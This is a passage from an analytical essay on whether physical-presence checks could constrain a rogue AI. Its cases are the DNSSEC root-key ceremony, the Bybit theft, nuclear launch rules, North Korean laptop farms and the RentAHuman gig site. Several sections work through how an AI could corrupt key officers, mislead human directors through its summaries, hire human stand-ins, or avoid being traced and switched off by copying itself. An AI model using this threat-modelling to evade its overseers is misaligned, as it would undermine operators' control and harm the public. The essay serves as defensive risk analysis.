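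5. The administrator loads Verisign's request from a USB stick. The laptop displays the keys and dates, and converts a digital fingerprint of the file into 32 ordinary words.
6. A Verisign employee, whose identity and job the others have checked, reads out the words from Verisign's own copy. Everybody compares them with the screen.
7. The administrator tells the program to sign and saves the result for Verisign.
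8. Staff switch the device off, seal the equipment in bags and lock it away.

Witnesses initial and time the steps, and the internal witness writes down any departure from the script. Members of the public can apply to attend. ICANN streams the ceremony live and then posts the script, the camera footage, the software and the logs. According to IANA (2026), the outside auditors have completed sixteen consecutive audits of the root key without finding an exception.

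The officers can't judge a file of cryptographic keys by looking at it, so they rely on the word list, a description of the file that reached the room separately. The 2022 procedure also let the Verisign employee read the words over a loudspeaker telephone if the participants knew the employee. An impostor with a cloned voice might pass that test today, but would also need Verisign's current key, because the signing program checks that this key has signed the request.

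### Corrupting seven people

An AI that wanted to misuse the root key would have to recruit people who can enter the building. PTI designed the numbers so that the chance of finding a willing group is below one in a million if 5% of trusted people are dishonest. The claim is easy to check. If each person is dishonest with probability $d$, independently of the others, the chance that every role has enough dishonest people is

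$$\left[1-(1-d)^2\right]^4 \times \sum_{k=3}^{7}\binom{7}{k}d^k(1-d)^{7-k}$$

The first part covers the four roles that each need one person out of two, and the second covers three officers out of seven. At $d = 5\%$, the chance is about one in three million. It is very sensitive to $d$, and would be about one in 400 if a persuasive AI could win over 20% of people.

The AI would also have to find out which people were willing. If it approached all fifteen and each had a 10% chance of reporting the approach, the chance that nobody did would be about 21%. The group would then have to get past cameras and access logs. Davies (2020), who runs the IANA functions, explains in *Root KSK Management in 2020* that the design aims mainly to prevent unnoticed entry, because ICANN can replace a key it knows has been stolen.

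Locks and officers cannot stop someone from computing the private key from the public key, which requires no physical access. IANA's policy requires a key strong enough to resist this for its expected working life. IANA currently estimates that at five years, although the last root key was used for signing for eight.

### When travel stopped

On 11 February 2020, the day before a scheduled ceremony, staff went to replace the lock on one of the safes but couldn't open it, even though the lock accepted the combination. A locksmith drilled for about 20 hours over two days and set off the safe's anti-drilling defences. Davies recalls worrying that the officers would have to fly home before anyone could reach the equipment. The ceremony took place four days late.

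By April the officers couldn't travel at all. ICANN's *Contingency Plans for Key Signing Key Ceremony* (2020) warned that without new signatures, DNSSEC checks would fail from July and websites would become unreachable around the world. The board approved four options, in order of preference: a normal ceremony, one with only the officers living in the United States, one with only staff in Los Angeles, and no ceremony. The last option meant asking network operators everywhere to switch off the checks at short notice.

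ICANN chose the staff ceremony and moved it from Culpeper to El Segundo. The officers for that site lived in Mauritius, Spain, Russia, Tanzania, Uruguay and the eastern United States, according to Murphy's *Coronavirus could cause “high risk of widespread outages”, ICANN says* (2020). Four of them mailed their keys, wrapped in opaque material inside tamper-evident bags, to four different employees who stood in for them. Seven people were in the building, according to ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19*. The officers followed by video call and could interrupt. The group signed nine months of keys instead of three, so nobody had to meet again until February 2021.

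Myasoedov (2020), a reader of a technical mailing list, had objected in advance that using the officers' credentials without the officers would "shatter confidence" in the system. The formula above doesn't support this objection. Only four people now held officers' keys. If each had a 5% chance of being dishonest, the chance that three of them were dishonest was about 0.05%, compared with 0.4% for three out of seven. But the formula doesn't account for the four stand-ins sharing an employer and a city. One manager could have given them all the same order, which scattering the officers is meant to prevent.

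The episode also shows that organizations can relax a strict rule they wrote for themselves. PTI and ICANN had required the named officers to be present, and they changed that rule in early April, about two weeks before the ceremony, after consulting the officers, the auditor and Verisign. To bring about the same exception, an impostor would have had to either fool all of them or cause a real shutdown of international travel.

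Davies asked afterwards whether a system that physically spreads trust around the world still made sense. ICANN has kept the system. It has again held four ceremonies a year since 2022, according to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies*, and staff plan to install six new signing devices in April 2027.

### The 2026 key change

Replacing the root key takes years, because the software that checks signatures must be set to trust the new one first. The pandemic disrupted ICANN's timetable. ICANN generated a replacement in 2023 but needed another when it upgraded its signing devices. It generated that key in April 2024 and published it in January 2025. Software that updates its trusted keys automatically starts to trust a new key after detecting it for 30 days. By July 2026, according to ICANN, more than 95% of the systems that report their status had adopted the new key.

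The new key took over on 11 October 2026, the second such change since signing began in 2010. Four days later ICANN declared the switch complete and said it was looking into reports that some systems had failed, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from the Japanese domain registry JPRS. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* reported only isolated problems, such as one administrator's older mail servers that had stopped delivering and a home router that had only the old key.

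ICANN will revoke the old key on 11 January 2027 and can return to using it until then. The logs published with IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 63* (2026) show that at the latest ceremony, in Culpeper on 12 November, participants signed alternative sets of keys for the first quarter of 2027, some for going ahead with the change and some for backing out. Staff are due to delete the old key in April and generate the next one a day later, using a different signature method, ECDSA. A large quantum computer could break both that method and the current one.

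### Bybit: three signatures on a false description

On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai. It was the largest cryptocurrency theft on record, and the FBI attributed it to North Korea. Bybit kept the coins in a wallet that paid out only if several authorised people approved, each with their own signing device. Ben Zhou, Bybit's chief executive, was the last of the three to approve that day.

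The thieves had tampered with the web-based software that Bybit used to prepare its transactions. The signers' screens showed a routine transfer between two of the company's own wallets, but their devices received a different instruction, which gave the thieves control of the wallet. These signing devices can display what they are about to sign, but for a complicated transaction they may show only a string of code. Zhou said afterwards that he hadn't fully checked what his device showed.

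The devices worked. Nobody stole them or copied their keys, and the right people held them and pressed the buttons. Possession of a signing device proves at least that the device was used in a transaction, and perhaps that a person took part, but not that the person understood it. It also doesn't prove where the person was, since North Korea's remote workers have paid people in America to host the laptops that employers sent them.

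Requiring three signers probably gave much less protection than it should have, because all three read the same altered description, and if it convinced one of them it was likely to convince the others. If each signer independently had a 10% chance of missing a false instruction, all three would miss it one time in a thousand. With a shared description, the chance was probably much closer to 10%. The same failure of independence weakens the friction model.

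In step 6 of the root-key ceremony, a Verisign employee deals with this problem by reading out words from a copy that hasn't passed through the laptop. Bybit's signers could have compared the code on their devices with one calculated on a separate computer. That is tedious for people who approve transfers every week, whereas the root-key officers do their check a few times a year, with an audience.

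Bybit replaced the coins within about three days by borrowing and buying more, and customers kept their money. By April, Zhou said, less than 4% of the stolen funds had been frozen and more than a quarter had become untraceable.

An AI that acts for a company might be able to put the company's officers in the position of Bybit's signers without breaking into anything. If it drafts the contracts and writes the summaries that a human director reads before approving them, the director depends on the AI's account of the company. A careful director would get some of the facts from somebody else, but one hired for their signature has little reason to.

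### Two officers and a coded message

Launching American nuclear missiles also requires people to be physically present. Two officers staff each underground launch centre for land-based missiles. When an order arrives, they decode it and compare it with codes from a locked safe that neither can open alone. Both then have to turn their launch switches at the same moment, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach them all at once. Normally a second crew in another launch centre has to do the same.

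The rule stops a single officer from launching a missile, but it doesn't establish who gave the order. The officers never see or speak to the president. They receive an encoded message and judge it by its format and codes. The president, who has sole authority to order a launch, can do so from anywhere and identifies himself to the Pentagon with a code from a card.

In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training as a missile officer, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the course and later discharged him. His superiors held that a launch officer didn't need to know. Officers underground couldn't tell a perfect forgery from a real order, so keeping forgeries out depends on secret codes and secure communications. Having two officers present adds a delay, and either of them might refuse.

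In the defence authorisation act for 2025, Congress declared it US policy that AI shouldn't compromise nuclear safeguards, including the checking of messages from commanders and the principle that carrying out a president's decision takes positive human action. The policy statement carries no penalties and provides for no inspections. A stricter 2023 bill, which didn't pass, would have denied federal money to any system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published the affirmation.

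Such commitments rule out a machine launching nuclear weapons by itself, but they don't specify how much of the information the president sees in the few minutes available for deciding may come from a machine. After Bybit, a rule that only requires a human to press the button seems inadequate.

### Shares: the certificates stopped moving

For most of the twentieth century, selling a share on the New York Stock Exchange meant delivering a paper certificate. Messengers carried certificates between brokers in lower Manhattan, and clerks sent them to be registered in the buyer's name. In the late 1960s, trading volume grew beyond what brokers' back offices could handle. The exchange closed on Wednesdays for the second half of 1968 so clerks could catch up, and by December brokers had failed to deliver about $4 billion of securities on time. Many firms went under or merged.

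In 1973 the industry responded by setting up the Depository Trust Company (DTC), which took in certificates from brokers and stored them in a vault. In 1975 Congress told the Securities and Exchange Commission to end the physical movement of certificates between brokers. Today the registered owner of most listed American shares is Cede & Co., a partnership that exists to hold them for DTC. When one investor sells to another, DTC adjusts the accounts of their brokers, and each broker adjusts its customer's account, all by the next business day.

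In October 2012, Hurricane Sandy flooded the Depository Trust Company's vault in Manhattan and soaked about 1.3 million securities certificates. Nobody lost their shares, because the ledger was kept elsewhere. Conservators spent months drying the certificates, which by then were mostly a backup for the ledger. Many companies no longer issue certificates.

Someone who wants to sell shares held as a paper certificate in their own name still has to send the certificate to the company's transfer agent, the firm that keeps its list of shareholders, with a signature guarantee from a bank or broker. The guarantor has to pay if the signature is false, so it often wants the owner to be an existing customer and to come into a branch. An AI with access to a brokerage account in a human's or a company's name does not face this requirement. Its obstacle is the broker's identity check when the account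 is opened.

### Bills of lading: possessing a file

When a shipping company takes cargo on board, it issues a bill of lading. The bill is a receipt and evidence of the contract, and it also gives its holder the right to collect the cargo at the destination. A trader can therefore sell soya beans while they are still at sea by signing the bill and handing it over. The paper bill passes through banks and couriers, and it sometimes arrives after the cargo. The carrier may then release the goods without it, in return for a promise to cover its losses if they go to the wrong person.

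English law, which governs a large share of the world's shipping contracts, long stood in the way of a digital version. Its courts held that nobody can possess something intangible, so handing over a file had no legal effect. The Electronic Trade Documents Act 2023, in force since September of that year, changed this for bills of lading and for similar papers such as warehouse receipts and promissory notes. An electronic document qualifies if a reliable system does five things:

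- it distinguishes the document from any copies
- it protects the document against unauthorised changes
- it ensures that only one person can control the document at a time, or several people acting jointly
- it lets that person show that they have control
- it ends the previous holder's control when the document passes to someone else

A person can possess, endorse and hand over a document that meets this test, as they could with paper. The parties can also convert a paper bill to an electronic one and back, and the old form then has no legal effect.

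Parliament in effect recognised that physical possession of a bill of lading guaranteed that only one person at a time could claim the cargo, and it allowed software to provide the same guarantee. An AI could operate such a system, though the legal holder would still have to be a human or a company. Adoption was slow at first, partly because a bill may pass through a dozen parties, and every one of them needs a compatible system, as do the courts and customs offices along the route.

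### Gold: the bars stay where they are

The Bank of England's vaults in London hold about 400,000 gold bars, nearly all of which belong to other central banks, the British Treasury and commercial firms. When one account holder sells to another, the Bank changes its records and the bars stay on their shelves. Customers of commercial vaults can own particular numbered bars, known as allocated gold, or hold unallocated gold, which is a claim on a commercial bank for a certain weight. If that bank failed, holders of unallocated gold would have to claim alongside its other creditors.

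In each case the vault's owner can refuse an instruction. In 2020 Venezuela's central bank sued the Bank of England over gold then worth nearly $2 billion, after two rival boards had each claimed authority over it. Neither board could take the gold without the Bank's cooperation. This is a form of official's presence that remains even when everything else is done through ledger entries, but it protects owners only as far as the custodian is honest and knows who is entitled to give orders.

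Bars do travel when a buyer needs them in another place or form. Early in 2025, traders who feared American tariffs rushed gold from London to New York, and the wait to withdraw bars from the Bank of England grew from days to several weeks. Much of the metal went through Swiss refineries on the way, because the main New York futures contract requires smaller bars than the London market uses. Owners also move gold to avoid depending on a foreign custodian. Germany's central bank brought home 674 tonnes from New York and Paris between 2013 and 2017.

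An AI that wanted to store wealth could leave the metal in the vault. If it wanted to build something, someone would have to collect steel, chips and chemicals and bring them to the site, but usually anyone could do this. At many container terminals, a driver can pick up a container with a code from the shipping company, and the terminal doesn't need to know who sent the driver. Europol warned in 2023 that drug traffickers were using stolen codes of this kind at European ports, and estimated that they had moved at least 200 tonnes of cocaine through Antwerp and Rotterdam this way.

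## North Korea's remote workers and the people they hired to appear for them

For about eight years, North Korea has relied on helpers in the United States, some of whom do not know who they are working for, to keep its citizens in remote computing jobs at Western companies. The scheme is the closest thing there is to a real test of whether presence requirements stop an actor who can only communicate. Thousands of workers, many of them in China and Russia, act only through electronic communication, and American employers put them through checks that assume an employee is a particular person living in the United States.

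The North Korean government takes an estimated 85 to 90% of what the workers bring in, according to the FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026), and spends part of it on weapons. Fortune (2025) put the takings at up to $600 million a year from American and European companies. The Bybit theft apparently didn't require anyone to appear anywhere, and it brought in about two and a half times that amount in a single day, so hiring stand-ins hasn't been the regime's most profitable way to raise money.

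### The document check

Since November 1986, American employers have had to check that every new employee is who they claim to be and may legally work in the country. *Optional Alternatives to the Physical Document Examination* (2023), a Department of Homeland Security rule, traces this duty to that year's immigration reform act, which also penalised knowingly hiring people without permission to work. Employers record the check on Form I-9. Within three business days of the employee's first day, employers must examine original documents, such as a passport, or a driving licence together with a Social Security card. They must accept documents that reasonably appear genuine and appear to belong to the person presenting them.

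The employee normally has to be present for the examination, but almost anyone can be the examiner. The form's instructions, as OMB.report reproduces them, let an employer designate any person, though the law firm Hunton points out that the employer remains liable for that person's violations. Companies that hired remotely often let the new employee find someone nearby to do the examination, which has the same weakness as letting a land seller choose the notary.

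The case for inspecting documents by hand is that an examiner can feel the card and see its holograms and tiny print more clearly, as DHS's *Optional Alternative 1 to the Physical Document Examination* (2023) explains. In March 2020, DHS let companies working remotely inspect documents by video, fax or email instead, on condition that they examined the originals later. It kept extending this exception until 31 July 2023. The next day a permanent remote option began:

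1. The new employee sends copies of the documents, front and back.
2. The employer examines the copies, then holds a live video call in which the employee shows the same documents.
3. The employer ticks a box on the form to show that it used the remote option.
4. The employer keeps legible copies in case federal officials audit it.

Only employers enrolled in E-Verify may do this. E-Verify is a free federal service that compares the details on the form with government records. If the employee presents a passport or a permanent resident card, E-Verify also sends the employer the photograph on file to compare with the one on the document.

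DHS concluded that the new procedure was at least as secure as a physical inspection, but conceded that it had no data on fraud under the procedure and couldn't tell whether fraud had changed during the pandemic. Its conclusion is plausible for invented identities, since a database query will expose a name that doesn't exist and handling a card won't. It is less convincing for stolen identities, where the name and number are real. Employers don't have to record the video call, according to Cooley's *USCIS Launches New Form I-9, Alternative Procedure for Virtual Documentation Inspection* (2023), so investigators may later find copies of the documents but no image of the person who presented them.

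The remote option is still in place, with stricter enforcement. Since March 2026, an employer that uses it without ticking the box, or without being enrolled in E-Verify, has faced an immediate fine, according to Morgan Lewis' *ICE Rewrites the Rules on Form I-9 Violations* (2026). The fine ranges from $288 to $2,861 per form. It punishes careless paperwork, but an employer can fill in the form correctly for an impostor.

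The move to video doesn't explain the North Korean scheme well, because the group that prosecutors charged this October had been getting jobs since 2019, before the pandemic exception began. Some remote workers also never go through the I-9 check, because companies don't have to complete the form for independent contractors.

### Where hiring asks for a body

An FBI notice issued on 13 October 2026 calls the hired helpers "facilitators" and describes Americans taking payment for a growing range of tasks. These tasks cover nearly every occasion when a remote employer might expect the employee to appear in person.

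| Point in the job | What the employer takes it to show | What paid Americans did |
|---|---|---|
| Application | A real person with a history | Lent their social media or professional networking accounts |
| Interview | The applicant's own face and ability | Appeared on camera or sat the interview |
| Identity check | The applicant matches the documents | Verified a false identity |
| Drug test or background check | This person's urine or fingerprints | Supplied their own |
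| Laptop delivery | The employee lives at that address | Received the laptop, kept it online at home or shipped it on |
| Meetings | The same person still does the job | Attended |

Most of these checks formally require the named person to be present. But the employer has never met that person and has no face to compare with the one on the screen, so anyone who consistently poses as them can pass. A fingerprint check has the same problem, because it can show whether the person who gave the prints has a criminal record but not whether that person will do the work.

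A stand-in is easier to detect when the worker uses a stolen identity, because somebody has to alter or forge a document, and comparing it with the government's photograph may expose the change. When an American lends their own name, face and papers, nothing is forged. *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* (Greig, 2026) reports that a court has sentenced a US Army soldier for letting North Korean workers use the soldier's identity.

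The workers also divide these roles among themselves. McKenzie (2026), in *The Women Behind North Korea's IT Worker Operations*, describes getting into one team's internal chat and following a new recruit through her first three weeks. The team has callers, whom it picks for their spoken English, and developers, who do the technical work. The recruit was a caller with no technical skills or interview experience, and within days the team had booked her to meet a client's chief executive. Developers already working for that client would handle the programming. She would have passed a liveness check, because she was a living person who really was answering.

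McKenzie believes an American staffing agency fronts for the team, placing its members with clients under false names. If so, the client is relying on vetting by an agency that is part of the fraud.

Some companies have caught fraudulent applicants without meeting them. Nisos, a risk intelligence firm, suspected that a 2025 job applicant who claimed to live in Florida was reading answers from an AI tool. According to *North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop Farms* (Mascellino, 2026), Nisos staff invented a hurricane and asked how the applicant's home had fared, and the applicant reported minor rain and wind. This test of presence is easy to run, but an applicant who took a few seconds to look up the weather would have passed it.

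### The laptop farms

Most employers send a new remote employee a laptop and can see roughly where it connects from. The North Korean workers therefore pay Americans to keep the laptops online in their homes, and operate them from abroad. Investigators call such a home a laptop farm. It is the hardest part of the scheme to do without, because someone has to receive the laptop at a physical address.

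The best-documented host is Christina Chapman, an Arizona woman sentenced to 102 months in prison in July 2025. The IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025) says the operation got workers hired at 309 American companies, used 68 stolen identities and brought in more than $17 million. Chapman received wages in her own bank accounts and shipped 49 laptops and other devices abroad, several of them to a Chinese city on the North Korean border. Investigators searched her house in October 2023 and seized more than 90 laptops. Notes identified the company and identity that went with each laptop, so a single search revealed much of the operation.

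Later searches found fewer devices in each place:

| Search | Places | Devices seized | Average per place |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Chapman's home | More than 90 | More than 90 |
| October 2024 | 8, in three states | More than 70 | About 9 |
| June 2025 | 21, in 14 states | About 137 | Between 6 and 7 |
| September 2026 | More than 40, all in Texas | About 187 | Fewer than 5 |

The Justice Department announced a combined total of 29 known or suspected laptop farms in 16 states for 2024 and 2025, and The Record gives the breakdown by year. The averages are rough, because some totals include remote-control equipment as well as laptops and some of the homes may not have been farms. But the decline fits the FBI's observation that the workers now keep more farms with fewer laptops in each, so that they lose less in a single raid.

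The September 2026 searches took place over five days. On 13 October the Justice Department (2026) announced them together with an Ohio indictment of 14 people. Police arrested two of them, both Americans. Ten others are in China, and the names of the remaining two are sealed. The department says the group earned about $3 million from more than 70 companies in Ohio, sixteen other states and Washington, D.C., between 2019 and about July 2025. Greig reports that the two Americans hosted laptops until 2026, and that the department didn't answer when asked whether the arrests were connected to the Texas homes.

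According to *DOJ charges 14 over a sprawling North Korean remote work scheme* (Otto, 2026), one of the Americans allegedly supplied a name and a fraudulent driving licence to help a worker get a job. The other allegedly hosted laptops under various names and received about $190,000 from five employers. A third man, whom prosecutors describe but haven't charged, allegedly kept about two dozen laptops online and moved more than $320,000 through accounts in false names. The group also filed false employment records in the names of more than 25 people, some of whom may have to explain those records to the tax authorities.

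### What the stand-ins cost the scheme

A sceptic of presence requirements can point out that hired stand-ins satisfied them for years at hundreds of companies, some of them very large. The stand-ins were also cheap. Chapman charged the workers $176,850, about 1% of what the operation brought in. The judge ordered her to pay the same amount back and sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison. Recruits who understood those risks would presumably ask for a lot more, but the FBI says the workers look for people under financial stress who are likely to do what they're paid for without asking questions.

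Prosecutors have tied only a small part of the estimated total to particular groups. The group charged in October earned roughly half a million dollars a year, less than a thousandth of the $600 million estimate. Nisos believes hundreds of laptop farms operate in the United States, while the FBI's three rounds of searches since October 2024 covered about 70 places.

Almost everyone American courts have been able to punish is a stand-in or a broker. Two men were sentenced this year for running laptop farms that served more than 100 companies, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*. Matthew Knoot of Nashville received 18 months, and the department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes* counted him and another host as the seventh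 and eighth sentenced in five months. The ten defendants in China are probably out of reach. If employers had never mailed laptops or asked to see a face, the workers would have needed nobody in America to receive the laptops or appear for them, and the FBI would have had no homes to search. When Chapman was sentenced, an FBI official went further and said the scheme couldn't succeed without willing Americans.

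The cases also allow a first guess at $p$, the chance of exposure in the simple model of friction. Chapman's operation reached 311 companies, including two foreign ones, before investigators searched the house. The two men sentenced this year reached about 100, and the group charged in October about 70. That makes three exposed operations for roughly 480 companies, or 0.6% per job if each company hired one worker. The true figure is probably lower, since the count leaves out undiscovered operations. Each job also involved several appearances, so the chance per appearance would be lower still. A scheme that needed hundreds of appearances would still run a serious risk of exposure.

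Spreading laptops across many homes replaces an occasional large loss with frequent small ones. Suppose investigators find any given home with a probability of 20% a year. A single home with 90 laptops has an 80% chance of surviving the year, but if it is found, the workers lose all 90. If the same laptops sit in 30 homes, three to a home, the chance that all 30 survive is about 0.1%. The expected loss is 18 laptops either way. The workers also have to recruit 30 hosts instead of one, any of whom might talk. In practice, a small farm is probably harder to find than a large one, so spreading out works better for them than the arithmetic suggests.

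An executive at CrowdStrike, a security company that helped with the Texas operation, told Otto that every seized laptop and exposed helper raises the cost of the scheme. The company's own announcement says a raid probably has a limited effect, mostly in the area where it happens. Both statements can be true. Presence requirements didn't keep the workers out, but the workers needed an address and an accomplice for every job, and somebody can find both.

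The requirements seem to have worked better where they were stricter. Chapman's workers also tried to get jobs at two federal agencies, and the IRS says these attempts were generally unsuccessful. Federal employers normally fingerprint recruits and check their identity in person before issuing a pass, much as the strictest federal proofing level requires, though this may not be what stopped them. An ordinary office job would be even harder to hold through a stand-in, because someone who came in five days a week and did the work would be the actual employee.

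### The FBI's advice and its price

The FBI tells employers that no single sign will identify these workers. It recommends layers of checks throughout the job, and says that using E-Verify, requiring a US passport or several kinds of identification, or verifying people live "can raise friction" for them. The evidence supports roughly that limited claim. A passport is useful because E-Verify returns the official photograph, so the employer can compare the person using a stolen identity with its real owner. This doesn't detect an American who is hired to appear for the worker and presents their own passport.

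DHS reminds employers that, in the I-9 process, they may not ask for particular documents because of a person's citizenship, immigration status or national origin. An employer that wants to see passports would be wise to do so in a separate identity check that applies to everyone, but about half of Americans don't have a passport.

The same notice warns that aggressive controls carry unusually high risks of false positives. Remote-control software, a change of address or a new bank account can each have an innocent explanation, and filtering out names that North Korean workers have used can hurt the people whose identities they stole. Suppose 20 of 10,000 applicants for remote jobs are North Korean workers, and a check catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of everybody else. The check would catch 18 of the workers and miss two. An employer who rejected everyone flagged would also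 turn away 499 honest applicants, more than 96% of all those rejected.

The argument for using live checks to follow up a suspicion, instead of to screen applicants at the start, is that they give an honest applicant a way to clear their name, which an automatic rejection doesn't. A video call or a visit to an office takes the applicant an hour or a day.

### What an AI would find easier and harder

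An AI trying the same thing would lack some of North Korea's advantages. The North Korean government backs its workers and can absorb years of losses while it learns which stories work. It also has people who can appear on camera. The live face swaps in the experiment by Firc and colleagues mostly failed, so an AI without such people would need better deepfakes or would have to hire someone to appear in each interview. The AI would also start without contacts.

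But some of that can be bought. Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian broker, sold stolen American identities that workers used at 40 companies, and was sentenced to 60 months in prison, according to the Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in 'Laptop Farm' Scheme*. CyberScoop reports that Didenko managed up to 871 identities and once sent a computer to Chapman's laptop farm at a customer's request. A broker like Didenko doesn't particularly need to know who the customer is.

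The stand-ins often don't know they are working for North Koreans either. The FBI says the workers post what look like freelance jobs on ordinary job boards and invent reasons for needing help, such as being Chinese nationals who need a temporary American presence or Eastern Europeans displaced by the war in Ukraine. An AI could tell the same stories. It could also tell the truth, since some people already accept errands from AI agents that openly identify as AI.

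An AI would be better than these teams at the remote half of the scheme. The team McKenzie observed had prepared about 1,200 identities in a shared workbook and used ChatGPT to write a persona's life story and a timed introduction for interviews. The team still had to train its recruits, calm their nerves and find developers for them. Some teams now subcontract the work to freelancers in Pakistan, India or Nigeria for a fraction of the salary. An AI that could program would need neither freelancers nor trainees, and could apply for thousands of jobs at once.

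But none of this speeds up the work that people must do in person. If an AI held 10,000 jobs and each host kept five laptops, it would need 2,000 hosts. If each host had a 1% chance of being discovered in a given year, about 20 would be discovered every year. Paying its own workers low salaries also saves North Korea little on stand-ins, and an AI with no salaries to pay would save no more. The number of people willing to help and keep quiet limits both North Korea and an AI.

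According to the FBI, North Korea's remote workers have begun paying Americans to go to companies, and to the homes of laptop hosts, to intimidate the people there. A remote actor can therefore send one stand-in to frighten another. This makes it less safe to assume that a nervous host will go to the police, though the threats also give the host a much stronger reason to do so.

The analogy is weakest on what happens after exposure. North Korea's scheme is already public knowledge, so it loses some laptops and wages in a raid, and the workers apply for other jobs the next day. An AI that acts in secret, against the wishes of whoever runs its servers, has more to lose. The payment records of one person it hired might lead investigators to an account that the AI controls, and from there to the company that could switch it off. An AI that had copied itself to machines nobody was watching would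 be closer to North Korea's position.

An AI that was only trying to make money might not need laptop farms. North Korean workers pose as Americans largely because sanctions forbid companies to pay them. A company with a human director can openly sell software written by an AI, and its customers won't mail it a laptop or ask anyone to take a drug test.

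## RentAHuman: a market where AI agents hire people

North Korea's recruiters have to find each helper themselves and invent a reason for needing one. An AI could avoid most of that work by using RentAHuman, a website that the software engineer Alexander Liteplo and a cofounder, Patricia Tani, opened in early February 2026. The site lists people willing to run errands, and an AI agent can search the list, pick somebody and pay them while its user does something else. The home page read "AI needs your body," according to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*.

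### How an agent hires someone

People use the site through ordinary web pages. Software can use it through an API, a set of commands that one program sends to another, or through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting AI systems to outside services. A job goes roughly like this:

1. The agent searches profiles by skill, place and hourly rate and books someone, or it posts a task with a price, the number of people wanted and the proof required.
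2. If it posted a task, people apply, and the agent or its user chooses among them.
3. The worker does the job and sends the proof, such as a photograph.
4. The agent or its user approves the proof, and the site releases the payment from escrow, where it holds the money until then.

How much of this happens without a human depends on the customer. The site's documentation allows for a person to supervise and approve payments, as Parolari (2026) notes in *La inteligencia artificial llevaba años amenazando con quitarnos el trabajo*. The money also usually comes from a human. An Iranian lawyer who signed up found that payments run through ordinary cards and bank transfers, according to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026). An agent therefore normally needs an account opened by a person or company whose identity the bank will have checked.

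The jobs have been small and sometimes odd. One agent tried to hire someone to meet its user, David, at the door of a Barcelona club at exactly 19:30 with a cold Pepsi. Another account, named Claude, offered $10 for photographs of a glacier with the location attached. A third offered $90 for the design of a robot shell and explained, "I need a body." People have also been paid to check that a shop exists, film an hour of their own lives and water a tree that looked dry. In Porto, someone earned €9 for walking in slow circles outside the city hall for ten minutes and filming it, and the listing gave no reason.

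### Sign-ups and paid work

Far more people signed up to work on the site than it had work for. Y Combinator's *RentAHuman*, a profile by the startup investor that backs the company, reports 500,000 users and $20,000 in monthly revenue after two weeks, or about four cents a user. The claimed number of users reached 539,000 by 20 February and 776,000 by July. In December RentAHuman claimed more than 787,000 profiles, so growth had nearly stopped. Profiles are easy to create, and having one doesn't show that a person has ever done a job.

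For *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Pulak Mehta and Aryan Deshkumar downloaded all 303 listings that were public on 20 February. A listing can have places for many workers, and these had 12,049 in total. Workers had filled between 0.8% and 2.4% of the places, depending on which of the study's figures one uses. The median price was $25 a worker, and more than a third of listings paid under $10.

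Requesters had marked 37 listings as completed, but 35 of those showed no worker hired. Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that requesters were collecting free work. To test this, one of the two applied for a job that involved following an Instagram page, then followed it and sent a screenshot. The requester never accepted the application, so no payment was due. This was only one job, and a requester who lost interest would leave the same record. But it does show that the escrow system protects workers only after a requester has accepted them.

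Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) describes how a reporter who had previously staffed snack stalls and sold blood plasma earned nothing on the site. This was a short trial in the site's second week, but in October Parolari still reported that some users received few offers or had trouble collecting their pay. The Iranian lawyer couldn't work at all, because the site listed paid tasks as unavailable in Iran.

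Competitors have done worse. When Iman YeckehZaare, a researcher at MIT, checked two similar sites in August, one had no open listings and the other had four.

### How many of the customers are AI

Of the 303 listings in February, 99 (32.7%) came through the API or MCP, and Mehta and Deshkumar call these programmatic. The site gives each route its own type of account identifier, so customers can't easily disguise which one they used. A person may still be behind a programmatic listing, since they can write a short script or tell an agent exactly what to post. Other listings may also be automated, because software can operate a web browser. Mehta and Deshkumar therefore reasonably treat 32.7% as a lower bound on automated posting, but it isn't a lower bound on posting by AI agents acting on their own initiative.

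Some accounts do look automated. One posted 20 listings under three different names, with a median of 28 seconds between them. Another asked workers to send results to an address that only works on the poster's own computer, which makes sense for a program but not for a person. But signs of automation don't show who decided what to ask for.

The sample covers two weeks, and 57% of the listings date from the first five days, when people were trying out a site they had read about. After that, the programmatic share of listings fell to 24.3%.

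A larger study, *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026), came out in September. Two coders read all 981 listings that searches returned on 31 May, and a third settled their disagreements. They excluded advertisements and offers of service, which left 779 tasks, 404 of them already cancelled by the requesters. The site labelled 676 of the 779 tasks (87%) as coming from humans and 72 as coming from agents or bots. Those 72 appeared under only 20 names.

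The site's labels are a poor measure of how much AI agents use it, although newspapers have used the 87% to argue that agents hardly do. In February the site had labelled all 99 programmatic listings "human", but its labelling may have improved by May. The founder, Liteplo, gave better evidence when he told Pérez Colomé, for *Hire a human* (2026), that humans who run or use agents post most of the listings, since he has an interest in claiming the opposite. Even the site's best-known job, in which someone stood in Budapest for two hours with a sign reading "An AI hired me for this job", came from an artist who wanted to try the service and paid $70.

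### Checking work the agent can't see

A human who hires a cleaner can come home and look at the floor. An agent has only what the worker sends, so it faces the same difficulty as a bank examining a stranger's selfie. YeckehZaare counted what the 779 listings asked for:

| Requirement | Share of listings |
|---|---|
| Written confirmation | 57.8% |
| Action in the physical world | 48.5% |
| Photograph | 37.1% |
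| Something that identifies the individual worker | 30.9% |
| Video | 26.6% |
| Work or evidence on several occasions | 19.4% |
| Evidence of the worker's location | 10.7% |

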